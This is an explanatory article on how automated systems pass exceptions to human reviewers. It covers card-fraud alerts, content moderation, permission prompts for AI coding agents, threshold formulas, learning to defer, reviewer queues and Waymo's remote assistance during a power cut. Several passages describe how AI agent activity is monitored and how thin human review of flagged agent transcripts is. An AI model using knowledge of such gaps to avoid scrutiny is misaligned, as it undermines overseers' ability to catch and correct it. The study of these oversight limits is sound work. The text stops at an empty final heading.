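# Exception handling by people in automated pipelines: what reviewers see, learn and lose

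## What is left for people when a machine handles the routine cases?

In exception handling, an automated system decides most cases itself and passes the rest, the exceptions, to a person. Banks do this with card payments and social media companies with posts. More recently, software companies have done the same with the commands that AI agents run on a user's computer. Passing a case to a person, together with any accompanying message, is called an escalation. The person who decides the case is a reviewer, whether they are a fraud investigator, a moderator or the user. A case that goes to a reviewer is a flagged case, and one that the system settles without a person is a released case.

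The idea of leaving people only the exceptions is older than computers. In *Shop Management*, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) described a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", each of which he felt he should initial. Under Taylor's remedy, the "exception principle", an assistant went over summary reports and pointed out departures from past averages or standards, both the especially good and the especially bad. Taylor wrote that this freed the manager to consider broader policy and study the people under him. The practice later became known as management by exception. Because the summaries covered the whole business, Taylor's manager saw each exception in the context of ordinary work, which a reviewer at the end of an automated queue may not be able to do.

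In the 1980s, automation researchers studied the people who supervised industrial plants and aircraft. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of automation" (1983) is the classic statement of the worry that automation can leave people the rare, difficult cases while depriving them of routine practice. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) raises the same worry about software agents.

### Payments, posts and permission prompts

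In fraud review, software scores card payments and investigators check the most suspicious ones. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues described how such a system works in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), drawing on the one their industrial partner uses every day.

In content moderation, a classifier (a program that estimates the probability that an item belongs to a category) scores posts and comments, and human moderators decide some of the cases. Hutchinson (2026), citing Axios, reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, does half of its content review with AI and expects that share to grow by the end of 2026.

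Permission prompts come from software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran commands or modified files (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default on its individual and team plans, and users are now asked only about the remaining cases (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

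### One payment, from score to outcome

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a phone online. The card company's server first checks the card's status, balance and spending limit within a few milliseconds. It then applies blocking rules, which are short if-then statements that investigators write by hand to refuse obvious frauds. The purchase passes both checks, so the company authorises the payment before any later steps take place.

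The software then adds context, such as the cardholder's average spending, the number of purchases that day and the location of the last one. Handwritten scoring rules use this context. In an invented example from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, a purchase made less than an hour after one on another continent receives a fraud score of 0.95. A statistical model, trained on past payments, separately estimates the probability of fraud. Investigators can check only a few payments a day, so the paper describes a system that ranks the day's payments by estimated probability and flags the top *k*, the number investigators can handle. This is slightly simplified, since real systems raise alerts throughout the day.

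If the phone purchase is among the *k*, an investigator calls the cardholder, learns that she didn't buy a phone, blocks the card and labels the payment fraudulent. The investigator typically checks the card's other recent payments too, so a single alert can yield several labels. The company usually retrains the model with these labels at the end of the day.

If the purchase falls below the cutoff, nobody calls the cardholder. Detecting a fraud then depends on whether she reads her statement. If she disputes the charge, the label arrives late, often after weeks and some paperwork. If she doesn't, the system labels the payment genuine after a set period, such as a month, and adds it to the training data, even if it was fraudulent.

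Posts come back to reviewers in a similar way. A harmful post that the classifier released comes back mainly if a user reports it, and a harmless one that it removed comes back if the author appeals. A permission prompt appears before the command runs, so refusing a harmful command prevents the harm, whereas the investigator spots the stolen card after the sale. The effects of an approval are harder to trace, because nobody may ever connect a damaged file with a command that a user allowed an hour earlier.

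### Three rules for choosing the exceptions

Under an uncertainty rule, the system escalates cases where its confidence is low. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, ranked comments for review by *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's estimated probability that a comment is toxic. The product peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Reviewers therefore receive borderline comments, some harmful and some harmless, and few obvious cases of either sort. They do not receive the model's confident mistakes, which are likely to include reclaimed insults, since the wording alone can push the score close to 1. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, describe the same rule for agents built on language models. The agent escalates when its estimated chance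 of being right falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error would be and how much a person's time is worth.

A highest-risk rule sends reviewers the cases with the highest risk scores, as in the fraud pipeline. The share of bad cases is therefore far higher in the reviewer's queue than in the stream as a whole. Fraud that resembles an ordinary purchase stays out of the queue, as do new types of fraud that the model scores as low risk.

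Kivlichan and colleagues used a simulation to compare ranking comments for review by uncertainty with ranking them by toxicity. They trained models on Wikipedia discussion comments, 9.6% of them toxic, and also tested them on comments from about 50 news sites, where roughly 2.5% were toxic. A simulated moderator who never made mistakes reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments, and the model decided the rest. Ranking by uncertainty gave the better combined result for moderator and model throughout. On the Wikipedia comments, switching from the toxicity ranking to the uncertainty ranking helped more than any change of model did. But when the moderator could read a large share of the comments, they caught more of the model's errors per comment read with the toxicity ranking. This happened at a smaller share on the news sites, where toxicity was rarer.

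The two rankings also correct different errors. A moderator who reads the comments with the highest toxicity scores can clear harmless ones that the model wrongly flagged, but toxic comments with low scores get through unseen. Ranking by uncertainty corrects the two errors more evenly. The models date from 2021 and no real moderators took part, so the result is evidence of which comments each rule selects but provides little evidence of how well people handle them.

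A listed-type rule selects cases by the kind of action, regardless of score. Claude Code's original permission prompts followed such a rule. Meta (2026) also has one, saying that people will keep a key role in its highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. The reviewer sees whatever mix of cases the listed types contain. A broad list of everyday actions produces a queue of mostly harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of their permission prompts, although an approval does not prove that the command was safe. A short list like Meta's produces fewer but more serious cases, and in an appeal either answer may well be right.

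Many designs combine the rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds an uncertainty rule to a list of action types. It proposes that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low in confidence. In Claude Code's newer default, Anthropic lets file reads, text searches and edits inside the project folder run unchecked, because they either change nothing or are easy to inspect afterwards. A classifier examines shell commands, web requests and most other actions. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, manual approval returns. The user then reviews actions from a session that has already run into trouble, a very different sample from the routine commands shown under the old default.

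### A day of 100,000 payments

Four terms describe how any of these rules affects a queue, and an invented example can define them. A card company processes 100,000 payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. The prevalence of fraud, meaning the share of cases that are of the kind the company is looking for, is 0.2%. Fraud made up about the same share of the European online payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues analysed. The company can choose a lower escalation threshold (setting A), which flags more payments, or a higher one (setting B), which flags fewer.

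| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 1,000 | 200 |
| Frauds caught | 150 | 100 |
| False alarms | 850 | 100 |
| Misses | 50 | 100 |
| Precision | 15% | 50% |

A false alarm is a harmless case that the system flagged. A miss is a harmful case that the system or a reviewer released. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 150 out of 1,000 or 100 out of 200. The figures in the table are for investigators who judge every flagged payment correctly. If investigators in setting A released 15 of the 150 frauds they reviewed, misses would rise from 50 to 65.

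Moving from setting B to setting A catches 50 more frauds but adds 800 payments to check. Which setting is better depends on the cost of a missed fraud and the cost of an hour of an investigator's time. Setting A's 15% precision is also closer to the best possible result than it looks. The stream contains only 200 frauds, so even a perfect model that had to flag 1,000 payments would reach only 20%.

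A low false positive rate can hide how much of a review queue consists of false alarms. Anthropic describes its check by a false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and a false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Setting A has a false positive rate of 0.85%, since 850 of the 99,800 genuine payments set off an alert, but those payments make up 85% of the investigators' queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises operators to convert rates into an expected number of cases for people to review, using the volume of actions and the prevalence of the events they are looking for.

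By the same arithmetic, investigators see fraud much more often than it occurs. They find it in 15% of the payments they open in setting A and in half of those in setting B, but only one in 500 payments in the whole stream is fraudulent. Among released payments, the share is about one in 2,000 in setting A and one in 1,000 in setting B, so an investigator who opened released payments at random to look for missed fraud could spend days without finding any.

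### Agents that act on their own

Companies are now moving more of the routine work to machines, but how well the remaining cases are handled is disputed. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation handles nuance badly, especially outside English, and that some of the remaining teams have half their former staff. Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average. Both accounts can be true, because routine cases can dominate an average over all content, and the employees were complaining about the unusual ones.

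Agents widen the problem because they take actions as well as sort cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that with every action, such as calling a tool or committing a change to a codebase, an agent implicitly decides to go ahead instead of asking. A bank knows how many payments it released yesterday, but the equivalent count for an agent would include every step at which it could have stopped and did not. The number of steps between stops is also growing. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

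The gap between what machines flag and what people review is wider inside AI companies than in the payments example. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that Anthropic published about the agents it uses for its own work. Each week, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity as potentially harmful, or one to two in every thousand. Further software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The authors, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and want governments to require such figures, also consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, people would need nearly two years to read them. The authors concede that staff could presumably work faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

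## Where should the line between machine and person be drawn?

The card company can choose between its two settings with a short calculation that uses the cost of an error, the cost of a review and a probability for each case to find the best escalation threshold. The choice becomes harder when reviewers make mistakes or run out of time.

### The threshold formula

Suppose a system has an answer to a case, and the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The system can act on the answer or escalate. If it acts, a right answer costs nothing and a wrong one costs *c_w*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c_w*. If it escalates, the company pays *c_l*, the cost of the reviewer's time, and the reviewer (for now) always decides correctly. Escalation is cheaper when *c_l* < (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, which rearranges to

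*p* < 1 − *c_l* / *c_w*

If a review costs $5 and a wrong action costs $100, the threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 0.95. At *p* = 0.93, acting without review has an expected cost of $7, so a $5 review is worthwhile. At *p* = 0.97, the expected cost is $3, and a review would cost $2 more than it saves. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.75 when an error costs four times as much as a review, and 0.98 when an error costs fifty times as much.

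When the system releases a payment, its chance of being right is the chance that the payment is genuine, so at the same costs the card company should flag any payment with more than a 5% chance of fraud. Moving from setting B to setting A adds 800 reviews, which cost $4,000, and catches 50 more frauds, which saves $5,000. Setting A therefore saves the company $1,000 a day compared with setting B, even though 85% of its alerts are false alarms.

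The formula is much older than software agents. Researchers in pattern recognition call it the reject option, because a classifier may decline to answer. C. K. Chow published the classic analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Under Chow's rule, the classifier rejects a pattern when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, which is set by how bad a rejection is relative to an error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply the rule to language-model agents and prove that no other threshold does as well if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that the agent is right on nine in ten of the cases to which it gives 90%.

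They also work out the effect of a constant bias. If an agent's stated confidence is *p* + *μ*, it escalates when *p* + *μ* is below 0.95, that is, when *p* is below 0.95 − *μ*. An agent that overstates its chances by four percentage points therefore has an effective threshold of 0.91. It acts on a case with a true *p* of 0.92, at an expected cost of $8, instead of paying $5 for a review. An agent that understates them by four points escalates everything below 0.99, including cases where acting would cost $2 on average. The expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction, and the language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested erred in both. A company could correct a constant bias by moving the threshold, but no single adjustment helps if an agent is overconfident about loans and underconfident about comments.

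### When the reviewer can be wrong

Now suppose that the reviewer decides a share *e* of cases wrongly. An escalated case costs *c_l* for the reviewer's time plus, on average, *e* × *c_w* for the reviewer's mistakes. Escalation is then cheaper only when

*p* < 1 − *c_l* / *c_w* − *e*

With *e* = 0.10, each escalation costs $5 plus $10, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Cases between those two figures would be worth sending to a perfect reviewer, but not to this one. At *p* = 0.92, for instance, the machine is right more often than the reviewer.

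Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. It follows that a single confidence threshold rarely suits a whole document, because a misread payment amount costs far more than a misspelt description. Some errors also cost too little to justify any review. If a review costs $5 and reviewers have a 10% error rate, this is true of every error that costs less than about $5.56, however unsure the machine is.

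Lonkar's paper is purely theoretical, but it lists what a company would need to measure, including how often reviewers accept the machine's mistakes and how often they change a correct output. The threshold depends heavily on which of these errors reviewers make. If a reviewer never changes a correct answer but accepts 10% of the wrong ones, the chance that a reviewed case ends up wrong is 0.10 × (1 − *p*). That is only half a percent at *p* = 0.95, and the threshold barely moves, to about 0.944. If the reviewer instead gets 10% of all cases wrong, regardless of the machine's answer, the threshold falls to 0.85. A company that knows only that its reviewers "miss 10%" cannot tell which threshold to use.

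The formula is also circular, because it needs a value for *e*, and *e* may change when the threshold changes which cases reviewers see. Suppose that with a threshold of 0.91 the reviewers get a steady stream of cases and decide 4% of them wrongly. The formula gives 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91, so the threshold looks right. Suppose that with a threshold of 0.80 they get fewer and harder cases and decide 15% wrongly. The formula now gives 0.80, so that threshold looks right too. The company cannot tell from the formula alone which threshold is cheaper. It would have to try both and compare the total costs, including the errors among released cases. Reviewers could also become more accurate at the lower threshold, since with fewer cases they would have more time for each.

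### Learning to defer

A single value of *e* also hides differences between cases. Suppose a moderation model is 70% sure about each of two comments. One contains a reclaimed insult, which a moderator from that community would judge correctly 95% of the time. The other is in a dialect that the same moderator reads poorly and would judge correctly only 55% of the time. A confidence threshold treats the two comments alike, although review would improve accuracy on the first and reduce it on the second.

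Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that automation involves choosing which cases to give to the algorithm, and that choosing well requires estimating both the machine's error and the person's error on each case. Much of the debate had instead compared the average accuracy of algorithms with that of human experts. Even simple versions of the case-by-case approach improved results on medical applications that researchers had already studied heavily.

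*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which takes the person's likely decisions into account when training the model. Deferral is the machine-learning term for a model escalating a prediction to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave a version that needs only samples of the expert's decisions.

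Each training case includes the true answer and the expert's decision. The model has two parts, a classifier that produces an answer and a rejector that either keeps the case or defers it to the expert. The classifier and expert are scored as a team, which makes an error when the classifier is wrong on a kept case or the expert is wrong on a deferred one. A designer can add a penalty for using the expert's time. Training adjusts both parts of the model together, so the classifier can be less accurate on cases the expert handles well and improve on the rest.

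The number of team errors is hard to minimise directly because standard training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, and this one jumps whenever a decision flips. Mozannar and Sontag use a smooth substitute in which "defer" is one more possible answer. Training rewards the model for the true answer on every case, and also for "defer" on cases the expert got right. They prove that the substitute is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the team's real errors. The resulting rule defers a case when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the machine's by more than the cost of asking. This is the formula for a fallible reviewer, with a separate *e* for each case.

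Researchers have since extended the method. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists versions for several experts and for numerical predictions, along with two-stage versions.

In its standard form, learning to defer assumes that the expert will be as accurate on a given case after deployment as in the training records. Those records may come from a time when the expert decided every kind of case, including easy ones. After deployment, the expert sees only the cases that the rejector defers. If this changes the expert's accuracy, the rejector's estimates will be out of date, and they will be hard to update because the expert no longer decides the cases the machine keeps. Learning to defer handles differences between cases well, but its choice of which cases to defer may still change the expert accuracy on which that choice was based.

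### When reviewers run out of time

The formulas also assume that a review is always available at the same price. Suppose that 3,000 cases a day fall below the threshold of 0.95, but perfect reviewers have time for only 1,000. The company then has to lower the threshold, say to 0.88, so that only 1,000 cases fall below it. A case just above 0.88 now goes through unreviewed with an expected loss of nearly $12, so one more review would be worth about $12 but cost only $5. Economists call the $12 a shadow price, the value of one more unit of a scarce resource.

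Lonkar accounts for reviewers' limited time by capping the share of cases, or the hours of work, that can go to them, and also limits the rate of critical errors. If no threshold satisfies both constraints, Lonkar holds that the system does not qualify to work unsupervised. The cap is fixed, however, while the value of a reviewer's time in a real queue changes with the load.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this change. In their model a team checks AI drafts, such as code changes or replies to customers. Tasks arrive at random and the team deals with them one at a time. After a glance at a draft, the reviewer has an estimate *π* of the chance that it contains an error, and decides whether to check it and for how long. An error that escapes costs *K*. Checking removes the remaining risk at a rate *κ*, which represents the reviewer's skill, so the first minutes of a check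 achieve more than the last. The price of the reviewer's time is *θ*, and it comes from the delay that each extra minute of checking imposes on every task waiting behind. The cheapest policy is to check a draft only when

*π* > *θ* / (*κK*)

This threshold applies to the chance of an error, so a higher value means fewer checks. The threshold rises with *θ*, which rises steeply as the team gets busier. In standard queueing theory, the average wait is proportional to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of time the team is occupied. That factor is 1 when the team is busy half the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%.

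Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads with the same number of tasks but more risky drafts in the second. Riskier drafts need more checking and cause more repair work, so the queue grows and the price of attention roughly triples. The threshold for checking rises from 0.106 to 0.329. A draft with a 25% chance of an error would be checked under the first workload but not the second. By their formula, a draft with a 50% chance of an error would get about 0.77 hours of checking under the first and 0.21 under the second. Because the reviewer stops once the remaining risk falls to the threshold, even checked drafts keep an error rate of 10.6% under the first workload and 32.9% under the second. The earlier formula took the reviewer's error rate as given, but here it depends on the state of the queue.

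The reviewers in the model respond correctly to the value of their time, and none of them is lazy or overtrusting, yet scrutiny still falls when it would be most useful. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the parameters as an illustration, so the figures show that the effect is possible but give little indication of its size in a real team. Their reviewers also pick which drafts to check, whereas software usually makes that choice in exception handling. Still, a company that adjusts its escalation threshold to fit its staff would face the same rise in the value of reviewers' time.

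Errors that get past review can also create work later. In another of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the review takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts later need repairs that average more than two hours. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it, so tasks wait longer on average than before unless the team is already fairly busy. A predictable threshold also lets people who are trying to get past the reviewers, such as fraudsters, learn how risky a case can look before anyone examines it. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some inspections random.

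### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The driverless taxi company Waymo had hundreds of cars in the area. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the reply. The assistants do not drive the cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they answer specific requests, and the car's software can use or reject their advice.

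Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with dark signals. At about 5 pm the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

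Over those eleven hours the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which the regulator defines as stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a March 2026 hearing, lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. It gives the number of stalled robotaxis as over 1,500, but there were 829 cars in the area, so the figure is probably a count of stops.

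Most crossings caused no difficulty. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also explains that Waymo introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, out of caution, and was now adjusting them to its current scale. The escalation rule had been tolerable when the fleet and the outages were smaller.

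By February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio can work if cars need help rarely and for unrelated reasons. In the power cut, a single cause left many cars needing help at the same time, and the average rate of requests is a poor guide to demand on such an evening. Outsiders do not know that average. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered questions from Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often its remote assistants intervene.

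The order in which people answer requests may matter as well as the number of people. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car could depend on freeing another first. He speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could create spiralling delays, worse than a staff shortage alone would cause.

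In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers respond to a long queue by letting more drafts through, whereas Waymo's cars waited for an answer that evening, so the congestion caused delays. Delay adds to the cost of a review, which lowers the best threshold. In the example with the $100 error, raising the cost of a review from $5 to $20 would lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80.

Waymo has made changes of this kind. The company told the regulator that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for help, and that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. Requests can fall because better information makes the cars' decisions more reliable, or because the company accepts more risk at the same level of confidence. The first is preferable, but outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributes to the reduction.

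### How many evaluations a guarantee needs

All these thresholds require a reliable estimate of *p*, which many systems do not supply. A company can instead have experts check a sample of the machine's answers and count the errors, but finding none is weak evidence of a very low error rate unless the sample is large. Lonkar calculates that a company needs about 2,995 independent checks without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand.

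Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, turn such checks into a method for deciding which tasks to send to a person. They study a workflow in which one AI model writes an answer and a second scores it and suggests improvements. The workflow releases the first answer that reaches a set score within a set number of attempts, and otherwise sends the task to a person. Lowering the passing score or allowing more attempts never reduces the share of tasks automated, but it can raise or lower the error rate among released answers. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether a given passing score and attempt limit are safe.

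Before deployment, the workflow runs on pilot tasks and experts mark which answers pass. For each candidate rule, the method counts the errors among the answers the rule would have released. It approves the rule only if so few errors would be unlikely with a true error rate at or above the company's limit. Testing many rules gives a bad one more chances to pass by luck, so the method makes the test stricter. It then picks the approved rule that automates the most work, or sends everything to people if no rule passes. Cho and Sun prove that the selected rule keeps the error rate among released answers within the limit, with a probability the company chooses in advance.

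The number of expert evaluations needed depends mainly on the quality margin, the gap between the company's limit and the rule's true error rate. With other conditions fixed, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number needed, because the random error in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. In a simulation with a 10% limit, 600 evaluations were enough when the margin was five percentage points, and 16,300 when it was one point. Cho and Sun also prove that no other procedure can avoid this inverse-square growth, even if it runs the AI without limit and chooses which answers the experts see. More runs show how often answers pass the verifier, but an expert still has to judge whether those answers are right.

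One test of the method used questions about financial reports, with a 5% error limit and a 90% confidence requirement. With 1,000 expert evaluations, the method approved nothing in 27 of 30 repetitions and automated 2.5% of tasks on average. With 5,000 evaluations, it automated 24.17% of tasks on average, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Releasing answers after several verifier scores in a row of at least 0.90 or 0.95 automated between 77% and 87% of tasks, but between 5.7% and 8.2% of those answers were wrong. Meeting the guarantee therefore meant automating far fewer tasks. If the 5,000 evaluations were extra work, a company would need to process about 20,700 tasks before the reviews it saved outnumbered them.

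Harder questions required even more evaluations. On a subset that involved several steps of calculation, the strictest rule, with ten attempts allowed, had an error rate of only 1.48%, but 800 evaluations were never enough to approve it under the 5% limit. The rule released fewer than one answer in five, so only a small part of the 800 evaluations covered answers it would have released.

The guarantee covers agreement with the experts. Their judgement defines the right answer, so a mistake they share with the machine does not count as an error. The guarantee holds only while the tasks come from the same population as those in the pilot and both AI models stay the same. A company that replaces either model needs a new set of evaluations.

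## What do fraud investigators and content moderators see, and what never reaches them?

An escalation threshold determines how many cases go to a person, but the rest of the pipeline determines what those cases look like and whether anyone learns the truth about the cases no person reviews. Card fraud is the easiest example to follow because investigators can usually settle a case by phoning the cardholder. Bank staff who look for money laundering rarely get a definite answer, and content moderators often decide questions on which reasonable people disagree.

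### Five layers of fraud control

The purchase with the stolen card passed through the five layers that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues distinguish: the payment terminal, the blocking rules, the scoring rules, the statistical model and the investigators. People review cases only in the last layer.

The terminal and the blocking rules refuse payments outright, for example after a wrong PIN. A refused payment does not enter the ranking that produces alerts, so investigators don't see when a blocking rule turns away an honest customer. The card stays active, and the company may hear of the mistake only if the customer complains. Blocking rules therefore need to be very precise.

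Scoring rules catch only the kinds of fraud that investigators have already discovered, and different experts write different rules. The model can find patterns that no investigator has noticed, but investigators cannot interpret or edit it. When a new kind of fraud appears, investigators can add a rule themselves, but the model changes only when someone retrains it on new labels.

Fraud investigators receive alerts in case-management software, which shows them the payment's details and the machine's risk scores before they call anyone. The paper warns that investigators might ignore further alerts after too many false alarms, a problem related to the approval fatigue that permission prompts can cause.

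### The alert-feedback loop

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues put the investigators' part of this process into a formal model. On day *t*, the company authorises a set of payments *T_t*. A classifier trained on the labels available up to the day before ranks them by estimated probability of fraud, with rank 1 for the riskiest. The alerts are

*A_t* = { *x* in *T_t* : rank(*x*) ≤ *k* }

where *k* is the number that investigators can check. Their answers form the set *F_t*, the feedback, which contains a label for every recent payment on every card with an alert. All other labels, whether from disputes or by default, arrive after a delay of *δ* days. At the end of day *t* the company therefore has fresh labels for a few cards and complete labels only for day *t* − *δ* and earlier. The paper calls the exchange between classifier and investigators the alert-feedback interaction. The classifier chooses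 the cases whose labels will train its successor.

The two sets of labels differ in age and in how much fraud they contain. Fraud makes up about 0.2% of the delayed labels but can be most of the feedback if the classifier is precise. The feedback also comes only from cards that an earlier classifier flagged as suspicious, so a model trained on it learns to tell fraud from payments that merely look like fraud but learns little about ordinary payments.

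Most earlier research had assumed that every label arrives the next day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one classifier on investigators' feedback and another on delayed labels, then averaged their two probabilities. Training one model on all the labels would be simpler, but the delayed labels would far outnumber the few hundred pieces of feedback. The researchers tested their method on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day. In the main test, the delayed labels arrived after seven days, the feedback classifier used the last 15 days of feedback, and the other classifier used eight days of older payments.

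The table below gives the results for the larger of their two datasets, from 2014 and 2015. The last column is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine payment.

| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | Fraud ranked above genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both kinds, pooled | 25 | 0.91 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 0.87 |
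| Both kinds, separate classifiers | 37 | 0.94 |
| All recent labels (hypothetical) | 30 | 0.96 |

Investigators found 12 more fraudulent cards per 100 checks with separate classifiers than with one trained on pooled labels. The classifier trained only on feedback ranked payments worst overall, yet it filled the investigators' queue better than a hypothetical model that knew the true label of every recent payment. A company that measures only the precision of its alerts would see good results and might not notice how poorly the system ranks payments below the cutoff.

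A standard correction for a training set that over-represents some cases is to give those cases less weight. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the feedback classifier, the number of fraudulent cards it found fell from 32 to 26 per 100, though they also had to use a different version of the classifier. They explain that the payments most likely to enter the feedback are also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gives less weight to the most useful examples. The correction did work when they picked the labelled payments at random from those over €500, because selection then depended only on the amount.

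Precision also depends on how much fraud there is. If investigators check 100 cards and 40 are fraudulent, precision is 40%. If only 50 cards were fraudulent that day, the investigators found 80% of them, but the company cannot calculate that share until the delayed labels arrive. The experiments replayed old records, in which a fraud that neither an investigator nor a cardholder noticed would count as a genuine payment.

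### Why investigators rarely see borderline payments

The uncertainty rule, which worked well for comments in the simulation by Kivlichan and colleagues, would give fraud investigators a nearly useless queue. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) reports the share of fraudulent cards at each score, based on 15 days of data on 2.4 million cards.

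| Fraud score | Share of cards that were fraudulent |
|---|---|
| Any | 0.13% |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.35% |
| Above 0.95 | 23.33% |
| Above 0.99 | 61.90% |

The model learned from a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments. Because fraud is rare, this pushed its scores far above the true probabilities. An investigator who checked 100 cards a day with scores around 0.5 would find about one fraud every three days. With scores above 0.99, the investigator would find about 62 a day.

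Carcillo and colleagues also tested whether a company should use a few of its checks for exploration, meaning cases chosen for what they might teach the model. They used 12 million payments over 60 days, with 100 checks a day. Replacing five of the riskiest cases with five random ones made the alerts significantly less precise, and choosing uncertain cases instead did not improve precision either. The test measured precision over the same 60 days, so it shows the immediate effect of exploration better than its longer-term value. Random audits also serve other purposes, such as estimating how much fraud the system misses.

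The most successful method needed no extra checks. Each day, the researchers added 1,000 random unchecked payments to the training data and labelled them all genuine, which raised the precision of the top 100 alerts by 5.84%. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, about two of the 1,000 labels would be wrong. That is a small drawback compared with the benefit of giving the model examples of ordinary payments, but nobody would have examined the two mislabelled frauds.

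### What has changed since 2017

In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described, investigators called cardholders about every alert. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a later textbook account of the same five layers, adds that in recent systems very high-risk cases can go straight to the cardholder, for example by text message, instead of to an investigator. This is faster and produces more labels, but too many messages could reduce customers' trust in the company.

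According to Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, the most advanced systems had by 2020 come to send most alerts to customers through mobile apps and messages. Fraud specialists received the payments that were not eligible for automatic handling and those where the customer did not reply. Specialists therefore no longer saw many of the cases that a single question to the customer could settle. But customers can answer wrongly, since someone whom a fraudster has talked into making a payment may well confirm it.

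Some fraud alerts never reach an investigator. Shen and Kurshan explain that banks set a fixed alert threshold from historical data, so a busy day can produce more alerts than investigators can handle. The bank drops the excess or sometimes puts it in a backlog. The dropped alerts can exceed 30% of the team's capacity. In the paper's model, once the team reaches its daily limit, the system treats every later payment that day as genuine, so two identical payments can be treated differently if one is made in the morning and the other at night. If nobody resolves an alert on a real fraud, the bank's records do not label the payment as fraudulent, and the next model may be trained on that error.

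Their remedy was software that chose a new threshold every hour, taking into account how much of the day's capacity remained. In a simulation using 724,000 card payments from 2016, it reduced fraud losses compared with fixed thresholds. But one of its inputs was the value of the fraud missed so far, which a live bank would learn only after customers complained.

### Money-laundering alerts and reports

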